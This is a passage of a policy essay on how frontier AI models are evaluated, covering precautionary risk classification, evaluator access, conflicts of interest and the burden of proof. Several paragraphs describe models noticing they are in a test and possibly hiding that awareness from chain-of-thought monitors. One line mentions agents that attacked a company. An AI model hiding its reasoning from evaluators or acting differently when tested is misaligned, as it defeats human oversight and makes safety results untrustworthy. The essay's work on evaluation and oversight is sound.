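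"Take precautions if a capability can't be ruled out" is too vague to serve as a rule by itself. Strictly speaking, nobody can rule out any capability in any model, because a better prompt or tool might always bring it out. A company that acts on this standard needs to say beforehand what would trigger precautions, such as a score within a certain distance of the threshold, and what evidence would lift them. Otherwise it can take precautions with one model and skip them with the next.

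Researchers should also keep such classifications separate from measurements. If a company classifies one model as "High" as a precaution and the next as "Critical" because of test results, the time between the two classifications does not measure the rate of progress.

Classification also leaves open how a company should respond to a dangerous capability. The company can delay the release, limit who can use the model or add safeguards. If it relies on safeguards, the important test is then the one that shows whether they work, rather than the one that measured the capability. The signatories of the European Code commit to testing safeguards under attack, and to testing them more thoroughly the more their decision depends on them.

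### Why access is not enough

Evaluators could do better work if they had more time with a model and more access to it. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was interested in a similar arrangement. One of the people who set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023 writes in Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the team should have worked inside and alongside the leading developers but had neither the money nor the access.

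More access can solve particular problems, such as detecting when a model thinks it may be in a test. Apollo Research (2026) explains that evaluators mainly detect this by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated in their chains of thought about being in a test. An evaluator who sees only the answers would miss this.

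But access alone doesn't show whether a model is safe, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Evaluators who can read every file still have to run a test that could come out either way, and they have to be free to publish the result. Even when they can read the chain of thought, they can't always tell whether a model knows it is being tested. If the model writes that it is probably in a test, that is evidence of awareness. If it doesn't, it may be unaware, or it may have noticed without writing it down. Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness, which would make silence weaker evidence that a model is unaware.

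Chen and colleagues add that people are calling for embedded evaluators before anyone has settled what makes a good evaluation of an agent. The evaluators who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face had records so large that they used other AI agents to search them, and they acknowledged that this had its own limitations and biases.

Evaluators also need to be independent. NPR reports that Accenture has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to companies, and that their press releases did not address the possible conflict. Evaluators who refuse payment can still have ties to developers. METR disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. The field is small, so a rule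 against all such ties would exclude many qualified evaluators.

Government testing doesn't guarantee independence from industry. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, the security tests run by CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards, may be rigorous but are not free of industry influence. CAISI tests models under agreements with the companies that make them.

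*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company could point to its outside evaluators after an accident even if they had only four days and no say in what to test.

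Some remedies are fairly simple. Under AEF-1, evaluators answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest, which is how the public learned about SecureBio's four days. Signatories of the European Code agree not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test released models and follow the Code's rules. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be, because developers can currently almost dictate the terms.

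### Who has to prove what?

Many evaluations will be inconclusive however much access the testers have. The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

The main result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was compatible with both a large fall in novices' success and more than a doubling. A regulator who had to prove that the models help novices could not do so with these data, and neither could a developer who had to prove that the models don't double novices' chances.

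A larger trial could settle the question. If about 5% of people succeed without AI and the models make no difference, researchers would need roughly 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. The actual trial had about 77 per group. Whoever bears the burden of proof has to pay for a trial about eight times as large or accept a decision against them.

The European Code mostly puts the burden of proof on developers. Signatories may release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must justify this in a report to the EU's AI Office and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They can use less than state-of-the-art methods only if those methods conclusively rule out the risk. If they can't find a qualified outside evaluator, they must treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty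 about the model's risk.

However, the developers propose what counts as acceptable risk. They define the risk levels, choose the safety margin and are the first to judge whether the model is within it. Because they set the standard of proof as well as bearing the burden of proof, an inconclusive test is less likely to count against them than it seems.

Requiring a government to prove that a model is dangerous protects companies from speculative claims. Apollo's imagined court case assumes a similar rule. But this rule also rewards ignorance, because a company that runs few tests and gives outsiders little time to run their own will produce little evidence against itself. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer when it controls the evidence, at least for severe harms. For a customer service chatbot that sometimes gives a rude answer, the cost of proving safety in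 advance would exceed the harm, and the company can fix the problem after complaints.

The strength of evidence needed can also depend on how easily a decision can be reversed. Suppose holding back a harmless model for a month does 2 units of harm instead of 10, while releasing a dangerous one still does 100. The company should then wait if the chance of danger is above about 2%, not 9%. Evidence too weak to justify a permanent ban can therefore justify a short delay, provided the company or regulator uses the month to run a better test.
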